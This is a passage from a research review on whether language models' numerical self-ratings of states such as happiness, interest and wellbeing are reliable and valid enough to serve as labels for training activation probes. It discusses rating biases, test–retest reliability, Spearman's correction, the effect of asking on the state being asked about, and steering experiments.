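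Within a model, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. A researcher could still use such a rating to predict behaviour after checking how it relates to answers on the task, but would be badly misled by taking it literally.

When all the tasks were pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Character prompts made most reports more stable but didn't restore the correlation in the other nine models. The honesty result mostly held across separate conversations, so self-reports can sometimes predict behaviour, but they seem to do so only when the question is specific and the behaviour doesn't depend much on the immediate prompt.

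Self-ratings of a current state have the advantage of being specific. "How interested are you right now?" is closer to a question about one card game than to a question about character. However, behaviour is only an indirect check on these ratings. A rating could track a state in the activations that doesn't affect behaviour on the chosen task, or it could predict behaviour only because the same prompt influenced both.

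### Which styles would affect a probe

A constant lean towards high or low numbers doesn't change a probe's direction, but the lean is constant only if the question stays the same. Suppose a researcher takes the model with a lean of 2 points and pools its interest ratings with its boredom ratings subtracted from 9. For the same state, the interest ratings will be 2 points too high and the converted boredom ratings 2 points too low, a gap of 4 points. Combining yes-or-no questions with scales, or English questions with German ones, could create similar gaps, because the leans Braun measured changed with both wording and language.

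A constant tendency to choose extreme or midpoint ratings is also fairly harmless unless the ratings cluster at one value, because it mainly rescales them. There is less evidence that these tendencies stay constant in models, because Meyer and colleagues left them out of their measurement model.

Persona prompts are a more serious problem. Han and colleagues showed that they can change a model's self-reports a lot while barely changing its behaviour, and the model's activations very likely encode which persona it has adopted. If the system prompt varies across the training examples, a probe can learn the persona along with the state. If every example uses the same system prompt, the persona acts more like a constant bias, though it will still distort comparisons with other models.

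Gating could make a model's ratings uninformative or misleading. If a model denies distress in every conversation, its ratings are uninformative but don't favour a wrong direction. If it denies distress only when the user has mentioned AI feelings, a probe trained on its ratings will partly detect that topic. Neither Meyer and colleagues nor Plisiecki and colleagues tested this, because their models answered questionnaire items without an ordinary conversation beforehand. A bias in the ratings that is stable under those conditions might still vary across the thousands of conversations used to train a probe.

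## Whether a model gives the same rating twice

Researchers can look for unstable bias by asking a language model for the same rating again. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. It differs from validity, which is how well a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. Researchers can repeat a rating in at least four ways, and agreement means something different in each.

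Suppose a model rates its interest as 7 after helping a user plan a garden. The researcher can send the same text again and sample a new answer. The same text produces the same activations, so a second 7 only shows that the first was not a chance result of sampling. If the researcher records the most probable digit or the expected digit instead, neither changes between runs, apart from tiny numerical differences.

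The researcher can also reword the question. Another 7 would suggest that the rating depends on the question's meaning rather than its exact words. Reordering the questions, or the options in a multiple-choice question, tests whether the rating depends on position, on a label such as "A" or on the model's previous answer. The researcher can also change the conversation before the garden plan. A steady 7 would suggest that the rating depends on the plan, but a long series of insults might actually change the model's state, so an accurate rating wouldn't always stay at 7.

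### Repeated samples

Much of the evidence on repeated samples comes from models answering as personas. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered the same survey questions three times as each persona. About 70.5 percent of pairs of repeated answers were identical, and stable differences between personas accounted for 82.5 percent of the variance.

A model can give the same rating repeatedly and still be inaccurate. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and answered a questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For 30 percent of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 scores were identical. Yet the models' overall scores did not match the published scores of the cases they were simulating.

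### Order, labels and earlier answers

Early work found that the order of options strongly affected models' answers. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey, with the answers in different orders, and recorded the probability each model gave to each option's letter. All the models leaned towards whichever answer was labelled "A", especially models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Averaged over the orders, the base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options on every question.

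The even split is not necessarily a failure, because a base model has no sex or health insurance to report. The tendency to choose "A" matters more for self-ratings, since it could affect any question with lettered options. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but they favored "A" about as strongly.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the order of questions changes a model's answers. They gave open models 71 personality questions one at a time, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, and repeated this in 250 random orders. The models always wrote their most probable token, so only the order could change an answer. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the 5-point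 scales. A model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3, so this is a fairly small variation on any one question.

Changing the order in that experiment also changed the conversation history. To study history separately, Tosato and colleagues compared paraphrased questions with and without the earlier answers. History made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues also found that history made answers more consistent in seven models, which they attribute to the models learning from the conversation. This added consistency is weak evidence of a stable state, because a model that can read its earlier answers can repeat them.

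Written reasoning made answers less consistent. In GPT-OSS, an open model family from OpenAI, variability rose with the amount of reasoning, and in three other families it was higher with reasoning than without. The order of the questions changed between runs, and the reasoning did too because these tests used random sampling. After reasoning, models usually gave a higher probability to the rating they wrote, even though the ratings varied more between runs. A model could give almost all the probability to 3 in one run and to 4 in the next. The expected digit from a single run would then miss most of the variation, so a researcher would have to average over several runs.

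### Rewordings and irrelevant instructions

Tosato and colleagues also tested 100 paraphrases of each question. Paraphrasing increased variability beyond the effect of order in the four models above 50 billion parameters, while the smaller models showed no significant difference. Adapting the questions to language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", did not make the answers more consistent.

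Rewording a prompt can also affect whether a model gives a rating at all. When Karmakar and Chatterjee used one paraphrase, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence rating for fewer than 5 percent of its answers on three of five benchmarks. With three other prompt variants, the share ranged from 29 to 100 percent. But the overconfidence they found on hard questions persisted when they asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, so a rating can be wrong in the same way under two wordings.

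In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) added irrelevant instructions to a wellbeing questionnaire while keeping its questions the same. The questionnaire, adapted from one for people, has 42 statements that a model rates about itself from 1 to 7. Half are reverse-worded, and totals run from 42 to 294, with higher totals indicating greater wellbeing. The researchers ran the questionnaire 20 times per condition, giving each item to a fresh copy of the model. They told the model to answer in a code block, end each sentence with a maths symbol, put a flower emoji after every word, judge whether a sad dialogue suited a newspaper, or dislike cats.

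| Model | No addition | Code block | Maths symbols | Flower emojis | Dialogue | Dislike of cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 | 204 | 194 | 199 | 199 | 195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 | 191 | 172 | 175 | 202 | 198 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210 | 213 | 194 | – | 253 | 236 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 161 | 165 | 173 | 183 | 167 | 155 |

Sixteen of the 19 comparisons with the unaltered prompt were significant. The largest shift, for Sonnet 3.7 after the dialogue, was about one point per item. Sonnet 3.7 has no score for the emoji condition because it mostly refused to answer, although it answered the same statements in every other condition.

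Within each condition, the models' answers agreed well across runs and related items. Tagliabue and Dung compare the models' behavior to a radio that jumps from one clear station to another after a slight nudge, and conclude that the questionnaire does not track a single stable state of welfare. They suggest that coherent answers from separate copies may require some stable internal reference point.

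A tendency to answer near the middle could explain part of that coherence. Because half of the items are reverse-worded, any constant answer gives a total of 168, and three of the four models scored within 10 points of this without the extra instructions. A model that always answered 4 would also pass the researchers' coherence test, which only required related items to have similar scores. The researchers acknowledge that models trained to express uncertainty about themselves may favour the middle. The extra instructions might have changed how much the models hedged, though average totals can't confirm this.

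### A reset tool that does nothing

Words that suggest how a model should feel can also change its ratings. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each tool call, the model had to rate its own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In the main condition, it could also call a tool that supposedly returned it to a neutral processing state, but the tool only sent back a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, the extra tool reported that the system was operational.

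Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points between a reset and the next call, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. After the neutral tool, they fell by between 0 and 0.57 points. No model succeeded at the task in any of the 200 runs. The tool's description was enough to produce the drop, even when the message after the reset was more neutral.

The models chose when to use the tools, and the reset tool's description recommended using it when strain was high. Unusually high ratings tend to fall afterwards anyway, so some of the drop after a reset may have happened without it. The neutral tool had no such recommendation, so it is an imperfect control. However, ratings also rose less over the whole session when the reset tool was available (by 0.65 instead of 1.60 for Opus), which the timing of the resets can't easily explain.

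Szeider also told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat the language about resets as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after a reset. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

The ratings may have dropped because the models wrote numbers that suited the story of a reset. Or the description may have changed the models' internal states, as a placebo can reduce pain, and the ratings may have reflected that change accurately. Szeider points out that the ratings are a poor measure of task progress in either case. The difference matters for training a probe, because in the second case the ratings could be good labels. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is correct.

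### How reliability limits a correlation

The word "reliable" has two meanings in psychology, as Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain. An experimental effect is reliable if it nearly always replicates, and the drop after a reset did appear in all four models. A measure is reliable in the other sense if it ranks cases consistently, which is what a label needs. A common index of this is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between cases:

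$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2} .$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the cases' typical ratings and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance between repeated ratings of one case. The full version also includes shifts that affect all cases from one session to the next. If repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the largest models that Tosato and colleagues tested, and the cases' typical ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the reliability is 0.94. If the typical ratings also have a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability falls to 0.5. A rating that distinguishes very different conversations well may therefore be useless for telling similar ones apart.

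Reliability limits how strongly a rating can correlate with anything else. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the classical formula as

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y} ,$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Random errors in the two measures cancel out on average in their covariance, but they still inflate the variances, which lowers the correlation. Since neither $r_{\text{true}}$ nor $\rho_y$ can exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho_x}$.

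If a model's interest ratings vary as much between repeats as between conversations, their reliability is 0.5, and no probe can be expected to correlate with single ratings at more than $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. An error-free probe that correlates at 0.6 with the model's typical ratings would correlate with single ratings at $0.6 \times 0.71 = 0.42$. Averaging four answers per conversation raises the reliability to $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$ and the probe's correlation with the ratings to 0.54. The probe's correlation with the state itself can exceed the limit, because training can average out random error in the ratings.

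Measured reliability also depends on whether the researcher repeats one prompt or uses several. Opus 4's average wellbeing totals under the six prompts have a standard deviation of about 9 points, roughly twice that of repeated runs of one prompt, so a reliability estimate based only on repeated runs would miss the larger source of variation.

### Spearman's correction

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed using the same formula in reverse to estimate the correlation that two measures would have without random error:

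$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}} .$$

In the example, $0.42/\sqrt{0.5 \times 1}$ gives about 0.6, the true value. This can keep a researcher from rejecting a good probe just because the ratings are noisy.

The correction becomes unstable when reliabilities are low, because it divides by a small, uncertain number. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

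The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* points out that related errors can raise a correlation. A probe trained on self-ratings is likely to have this problem. In the earlier example, the rating is $r = 0.6 s + 0.48 c + 0.64 e$, where $s$ is the state, $c$ is the user's mood and $e$ varies between answers. Repeated answers correlate at 0.59. The probe's output is $0.6 s + 0.48 c$, which correlates with a single rating at 0.77. Because the correction removes random error but treats the user's mood as part of the true value, it raises this correlation to $0.77/\sqrt{0.59} = 1.0$, even though the probe correlates with the state at only 0.78.

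### Consistent ratings of the wrong thing

A rating can stay the same however often a researcher asks and still not be trustworthy. A model that answers 7 to every question would pass all four tests of consistency. The reliability of its ratings is undefined, because the formula gives zero divided by zero, and a probe could learn nothing from them. Response styles can also create agreement, as Meyer and colleagues found on questionnaires with few reverse-worded items.

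Checking that the ratings vary between conversations would detect a model that always answers 7, but not one that consistently reports the mood of the text. Such a model might rate its happiness as 2 after every message about a death and 8 after every message about a wedding, however the question is worded or the options are ordered. Its reliability would be close to 1, so the square-root limit would allow a nearly perfect correlation between its ratings and its internal state, even though the actual correlation could be zero.

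Self-reports can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters in long conversations and repeatedly rated themselves. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the average self-ratings of characters with strong traits rose by 0.20, while observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format. The self-ratings may have reflected the description in the prompt more than the model's behaviour.

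### Inconsistent ratings of a changing state

A model's ratings may be inconsistent because its state varies, so inconsistency doesn't show that the model has no state to report. Suppose a state has a variance of 1 and its values on two occasions correlate at 0.2. Suppose also that each rating equals the current state plus random error with a variance of 0.1. The two ratings then correlate at only $0.2/1.1 = 0.18$, even though each has a 0.95 correlation with the state when the rating was given.

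A researcher who took 0.18 as the reliability would calculate a maximum correlation of 0.43 and conclude that the ratings were nearly worthless. Applying Spearman's correction to the ratings' correlation of 0.95 with a perfect probe would give 2.2, which is impossible for a correlation. Both formulas assume that the true value stayed the same between measurements.

When two ratings differ, the model's state could also have differed, depending on what the researcher repeated. If the text was identical, the difference in ratings came from sampling. If the researcher reworded a question after a fixed reply, the state during the reply was the same, so the wording must have affected the rating directly or changed the state before the model answered. If the order or history changed, the earlier text was different, so the state may have been different too.

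*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) helps separate noise from change by comparing repeat ratings with and without an event in between. Eight models answered a personality questionnaire as characters, then answered it again, either with no event or after a described life event and a reflection on it. Trait scores changed by an average of 0.03 to 0.08 without an event and 0.10 to 0.24 with one, a clear difference in every model. The change after an event was therefore more than noise, though the models may only have been writing what suited the story.

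Researchers could test happiness ratings the same way, by comparing how much they change after good news and after a neutral conversation of the same length. An immediate retest would be a weaker control because scores can change during neutral conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, questionnaire scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of five models, although nothing in them gave the characters a reason to get worse.

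## How asking for a rating changes the state being rated

Asking a model to rate its state may change that state, an effect of measurement called reactivity. Comparing ratings from before and after an event makes sense only if the first question did not change the model's state. A rating affected by reactivity could accurately reflect the state after the question but reveal little about the state during the reply.

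### Reactivity in people

Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, tested whether reporting an emotion changes the body's response to it. Volunteers counted backwards in sevens or thirteens from five-digit numbers while an evaluator told them over an intercom that they were doing badly. The evaluator sounded annoyed and incompetent with one group, to make them angry, and warm with another, so that they would blame themselves and feel ashamed. A third group worked alone at a computer and heard no criticism. About half of each group rated their emotions before and after the task. The others answered the same number of questions about their use of technology, on the same scales.

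The researchers then recorded heart activity during a memory task in which nobody criticised the volunteers. The hearts of angry people who had answered the technology questions pumped 1.74 litres a minute more than at rest, compared with 0.35 litres more for angry people who had rated their emotions. Blood vessels tightened in the angry people who had rated their emotions and widened in those who had answered the technology questions. The choice of questionnaire made no significant difference to either measure in the ashamed group or the group that heard no criticism.

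The result needs replication because there were only 15 to 19 people for each combination of emotion and questionnaire. Kassam and Mendes suspect that the emotion questions made angry people ruminate, which ashamed people do anyway, but they did not test this. Observers who watched silent videos of the volunteers saw no difference between those who had rated their emotions and those who had not. Asking about a state can therefore change it without any visible change in behaviour.

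A question can also shape an answer without changing any state that existed beforehand. In *Measurement*, a review of research on self-reports, Schwarz explains that people can rarely retrieve a ready-made opinion and usually form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In one survey, fewer people supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children if the interviewer had first asked about a serious defect in the baby. The drop was 19.5 percentage points among younger people, but there was none among those aged 65 and over.

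The answer options can have a similar effect. When German respondents chose from options that started at "up to 2 1/2 hours" of television a day, 37.5 percent reported watching more than that. When the options ended at "more than 2 1/2 hours", 16.2 percent did. Both groups presumably watched about the same amount, so the options changed their estimates.

A model's rating could go wrong because the question changed an existing state, or because the model produced an answer that doesn't depend on any earlier state.

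### Readings before and after the question

Martorell and Bianchi tested for reactivity in eight chat models: three LLaMA models (1 to 8 billion parameters), four Gemma models (1 to 27 billion) and one Qwen model (7 billion). Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations. At every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness, and compared the ratings with readings from probes they had built without using ratings.

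They took an average reading of each probe over the model's last reply before the rating question. They also read each probe at the token that opens the model's answer to that question, and at the token that opens its next reply when the user sends an ordinary message instead. These last two positions follow the same conversation and differ only in the latest message, so comparing them shows the effect of the rating question.

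The table gives the association between the rating and the probe's reading, averaged over the eight models and adjusted for the turn. A value of 0.33 means that the rating is a third of a standard deviation higher when the reading is one standard deviation higher.

| State | Average over the last reply | Start of the last reply | Start of the answer to the rating question | Start of the next ordinary reply |
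|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsiveness | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Before the rating question, the probe had a significant positive association with the ratings in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those it explained an average of 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings within a conversation. After the question, the association was significant and positive in 19 combinations, and the average was 13.6 percent. Both averages are inflated because they include only significant results. Across all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0 percent before the question and 8.4 percent after it. The highest of these figures, 13.6 percent, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.37.

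The researchers checked two simpler explanations for the gap. The first was that averaging the probe's readings over a whole reply might weaken the association, but using only the first token of the last reply did about as badly. The second was that the question might refer to the wrong moment, since it asks how the model feels now and the earlier probe reading comes from the reply. When they asked how the model had felt while writing its last reply, the association with the probe during that reply rose by 0.03 to 0.05 for interest, focus and impulsiveness and did not change significantly for happiness. It stayed at or below 0.11 for every state.

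A poor probe could also produce weak associations, but these probes, though imperfect, clearly respond to how the model is writing. When the researchers steered replies along each probe's direction, another model identified which of two replies was happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive with a median accuracy of 82 percent. The probes also distinguished replies written under opposite instructions, such as to be as happy or as sad as possible, in the expected direction in all 32 combinations.

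### How far the question moves the probes

The rating question shifted the probes' readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from where they were at the start of an ordinary reply. On average, the readings moved toward less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive states.

A question about the length of the last reply moved the readings about as far as a question about the state itself, and in the same direction. For happiness, the average shift was −2.81 standard deviations after the question about happiness and −2.85 after the question about length. Questions about the reply's formality or the user's state had similar effects. The subject of the question hardly affected the size of the shift, unlike in Kassam and Mendes's experiment, where questions about emotions and questions about technology affected angry people differently.

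The answer format may explain much of the shift of 3.1 standard deviations. Each question required a rating, while the researchers built the probes from ordinary replies. A model about to write one digit may differ along the probes' directions from a model about to write a paragraph, without being less happy in any useful sense. The shift is good evidence that the activations change, but weak evidence that the question lowers a model's mood.

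The rating question also changes which cases have high readings and which have low ones. This harms a probe, whereas a shift of the same size in every case would not. For happiness, readings at the start of one ordinary reply and the next correlated at 0.58, even though a whole reply and a new user message came between them. The correlation was only 0.17 between readings at the start of the answer to the rating question and those at the start of the next ordinary reply. For focus, the corresponding correlations were 0.57 and 0.00. A researcher who reads the probe at the answer will therefore learn little about which conversations would otherwise have had high readings.

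The rating is more strongly associated with the activations after its own question than with those after another question. Happiness ratings had an association of 0.33 with the happiness probe when it was read after the happiness question, but only 0.07 when it was read after the length question at the same turn. So the happiness question adds something to the activations that the length question does not, and the rating depends on that addition or at least correlates with it.

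The earlier conversation still seems to have some influence on the state after the question is asked. When the researchers compared conversations at the same turn, the correlation between ratings and the probe reading taken after the question rose from 0.14 at the first turn to 0.30 over the last four. If the question had completely replaced the state, the length of the conversation should have made no difference. The correlation with the reading taken before the question stayed at about 0.1 throughout.

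Ratings and probe readings also moved in opposite directions as conversations went on. Between the first and tenth turns, happiness ratings rose by 0.70 points on average, while the probe's readings during the replies fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Interest and focus showed the same pattern. Without the adjustment for turn, 11 of the 32 associations between ratings and probe readings taken before the question were significantly negative, and only 7 were significantly positive. A probe trained on ratings pooled from every turn could learn to score later replies as happier, even though the independently built probe gave them lower happiness readings on average.

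### Ratings of different states and different people

A focus rating should track focus more closely than happiness. After the model was asked for a rating, the rating had its strongest association with the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and randomly matching ratings to probes would give 8. In LLaMA 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the happiness probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. A probe trained on that model's focus ratings might well end up closer to the happiness direction than to the focus direction.

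A finer test found that ratings matched their own probes slightly better than chance. On average, a rating's association with its own probe was 0.08 lower than its association with the strongest of the other three, compared with 0.15 lower under random matching. The difference from chance was not significant for any one state. Similarity between the probes explained little of the confusion. The angle between two probes' directions explained 3 percent of the variation in how strongly a rating was associated with the wrong probe, and the correlation between their readings explained 11 percent.

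Ratings of different states also resembled each other more than the probes did. The average correlation between two ratings was 0.23, compared with −0.10 between two probes during the reply and 0.02 after the question. These averages hide large differences between pairs:

| Pair of states | Ratings | Probes during the reply | Probes after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and interest | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
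| Happiness and focus | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Interest and focus | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Happiness and impulsiveness | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Interest and impulsiveness | 0.11 | −0.53 | −0.17 |
| Focus and impulsiveness | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

The happiness and interest probes correlate strongly, so similar ratings of those two states are expected. Focus ratings are harder to explain, because they rise and fall with the other two although little in the probe readings explains why. If the model's tendency to give high numbers varied between turns, it would have raised impulsiveness ratings too, but those correlate only weakly with the rest. The shared variation looks more like the effect of a general impression of how well the conversation is going, which raises all the favourable ratings together.

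Martorell and Bianchi also asked each model to rate the user and, in the third person, "the assistant". Self-ratings had associations of 0.31 to 0.44 with ratings of the assistant and 0.27 to 0.38 with ratings of the user. Self-ratings of happiness were somewhat more strongly associated with ratings of the assistant (0.39) than of the user (0.27), while self-ratings of focus were more strongly associated with ratings of the user (0.38 compared with 0.31).

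Some overlap is reasonable, because a gloomy conversation could lower both the user's mood and the model's happiness reading. The weak match with the assistant is more informative, because the assistant is the model, and a rating that measured the model's own state well should hardly change when the question refers to the model in the third person.

### Where steering has its effect

Steering along a state's probe changed the matching rating in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Switching from steering against the probe's direction to steering equally strongly along it raised happiness ratings by 2.1 points on average and the other ratings by about 1 point. In two combinations, focus in Gemma 4B and impulsiveness in Gemma 1B, the rating moved significantly in the opposite direction to the steering.

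Random directions sometimes moved ratings as much as the probes' directions did. In LLaMA 3B, the probes' directions moved ratings of interest, focus and impulsiveness more than any of 20 random directions of the same length, but 7 of the 20 moved the happiness rating more than the happiness probe's direction did. In LLaMA 1B, only the happiness probe's direction had a larger effect than all the random ones, and some random directions changed the focus rating by nearly 4 points.

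The researchers replayed conversations with LLaMA 3B and steered the model during only some parts of them, to find out when steering affects the rating. The table shows how many points the rating changed between steering in one direction and steering in the opposite direction.

| State | Everything | All text before the question | Last reply only | From the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
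| Happiness | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.86 |
| Impulsiveness | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.36 |

Nearly all of the effect on the ratings came from steering the question and the start of the answer. Focus was a partial exception, because steering the whole earlier conversation had 29 percent of the full effect. Steering the last reply barely affected the ratings, even though it moved the probe's readings during that reply by 9 to 16 times their normal standard deviation.

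In a replay, the words of the reply stay the same however strongly the researcher steers the activations. A model that judged its happiness from those words would therefore give the same rating with or without steering, as LLaMA 3B did. This fits Schwarz's description of people who form their answers when asked. However, the position test covered only one small model, and an effect of focus from earlier in the conversation suggests that states may differ.

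### Model size and other limits

The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so applying the results to larger models depends on how they change with size. The association between the self-rating and the probe reading taken before the question did not improve significantly as models grew. It changed by 0.010 per doubling of size in the LLaMA family and by −0.002 in the Gemma family. Even if the LLaMA trend were real and continued, ten more doublings, from 8 billion parameters to about 8 trillion, would add only 0.10.

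Asking for a rating shifted the probe readings less in larger models. The shift shrank by 0.28 standard deviations per doubling of model size in LLaMA and by 0.11 in Gemma. Larger models' self-ratings were also easier to tell apart from their ratings of the user, and their ratings of different states were less alike. But the ratings were no more specific to the corresponding probes, and in Gemma they were slightly less so.

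After the question, the association between ratings and probes grew with model size in LLaMA but not in Gemma. The LLaMA increase came from interest and impulsiveness, while the association for happiness fell. The strongest result in the study was for interest in LLaMA 8B, where the association was 0.11 before the question and 0.88 after it. With three models in one family and four in the other, a single unusual model can create or hide a trend.

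The researchers ran the models with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Rounding could blur small differences in the activations, but it would affect readings before and after the question alike, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them. A more serious limit is that they worded each question only one way. Other studies have found that rewording a question or adding irrelevant instructions can change a model's self-ratings, and a question that let the model answer in a sentence might change the probe readings much less.

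### The first version found strong agreement

Martorell's first version of the study, from March 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the expected digit correlated at 0.40 to 0.76 with the probe's reading before the question. Martorell concluded that even small models can report on some of their internal states and that self-ratings could usefully complement probes. The October version tested a LLaMA model of the same size and found almost no association before the question:

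| State | March: correlation before the question | October: association before the question | October: association after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Interest | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Impulsiveness | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The October figures measured after the question are mostly closer to the March figures, but Martorell described the March readings as taken before the question. The effect of model size also changed. In March, the paper reported that agreement on happiness and interest increased with model size, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 respectively for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

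Most of the March results came from one model and 40 conversations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Two other LLaMA models received the full set of probes, but Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 7B received only the happiness probe. The October version tested all four states in eight models, with 100 conversations each. Forty of the topics were meant to bring out one extreme of a state.

The probes also differ, because only the October version divided each coordinate by its variance. Martorell tested the probes mainly on separate texts in March and inside the conversations in October. When comparing average agreement across model sizes in March, Martorell also left out two combinations in which steering moved the rating the wrong way. This favours agreement, because it uses the ratings to decide which probes to keep. The October version kept all 32 combinations.

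The March version also pooled 400 readings from all ten turns to calculate its correlations, while the October version adjusts for the turn. If ratings and readings both rise as a conversation goes on, pooling makes them correlate even if they are unrelated at any given turn. But pooling probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the versions' results. The March version also reported correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 across conversations at the first turn alone, which a rise over the conversation can't affect. The corresponding October average, over all models and states, was 0.13.

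In LLaMA 3B, the interest and focus probe scores rose over the conversation in the March version but fell in the October version, while the ratings rose in both. Martorell and Bianchi do not discuss the earlier results or say which change caused the reversal. The October version is the stronger evidence because it has more models, more controls and better tests of its probes. But such a large reversal in a model of the same size suggests that results like these depend heavily on how researchers build the probe and sample the conversations.

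### When the probe reads the answer

Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge another possible cause of the stronger association after the question. They take the probe reading at the token just before the digit, when the model is already computing its answer. A model that is about to give a high happiness rating may have activations that resemble those of a happy reply, simply because both involve the idea of being happy. The probe would then match the rating because it was detecting the answer the model was about to give.

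The controls don't rule out the possibility that the probe is detecting an answer that is still forming. That would explain why happiness ratings match the probe after the happiness question but not after the length question. It would also explain why steering works from the question onwards, because steering towards happiness at that point could directly change which digit the model chooses. So the 13.6 percent may overstate how well ratings reflect even the state after the question.

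The problem is worse for a researcher who trains a probe on the ratings. In the earlier example of a noisy rating, $r = 0.6 s + 0.8 e$, the probe measured the state $s$ perfectly because the activations did not encode the error $e$. Whether they encode it depends on where the researcher reads them. Suppose $e$ comes from how the model turns the question into a number, such as a preference for 7 that varies with the wording of the conversation. During the reply, the activations may not encode $e$, because the model has not yet begun to choose a number. At the start of the answer, the activations determine the probability of each digit, so they must encode the resulting rating, including $e$. If they encode $0.6 s + 0.8 e$ along a single direction, a probe trained there can reach an $R^2$ of 1.0, while its output correlates with the state at only 0.6.

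Reading the activations at the answer can therefore turn random error into systematic error. The only error that stays random comes from sampling the digit, which happens after those activations are computed. Using the expected digit instead of the sampled one removes that error too.

For this reason, a researcher who compares several token positions and keeps the one with the highest $R^2$ will tend to choose the answer position. Probing only the middle layers is not a reliable safeguard, because steering at the last token before Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings worked best about halfway through the network.

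Activations recorded before the model is asked for a rating aren't affected by the answer it is forming, and for confidence they still contain a signal that feeds into the later rating. For happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness, however, readings taken during the reply barely predicted the ratings. A probe trained on the reply's activations with those ratings as labels would therefore learn very little about those states.

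## Whether causal access or agreement with a probe makes a rating a valid label

Steering can change a model's happiness rating, and the rating correlates somewhat with a happiness probe. Either fact could be used to defend ratings as labels. If the state helps to produce the rating, the rating should carry some information about the state. If a rating and a probe agree, both are unlikely to be wrong.

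The argument from causes has three steps:

1. The state causes the report.
2. A report caused by a state carries information about that state.
3. A report that carries information about a state can serve as a label for it.

### Whether the state causes the report

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This definition excludes a model's account of how it wrote a poem but includes a correct report of its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, even if the model infers the temperature from text it has just written.

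Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets stricter conditions. The model's description of its state must be accurate and must change when the state changes. The state must influence the description through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register that it is in the state before reporting it, so a model that is pushed towards the word "love" and then completes "I am thinking about" with that word would not count. Lindsey tests this last condition only indirectly.

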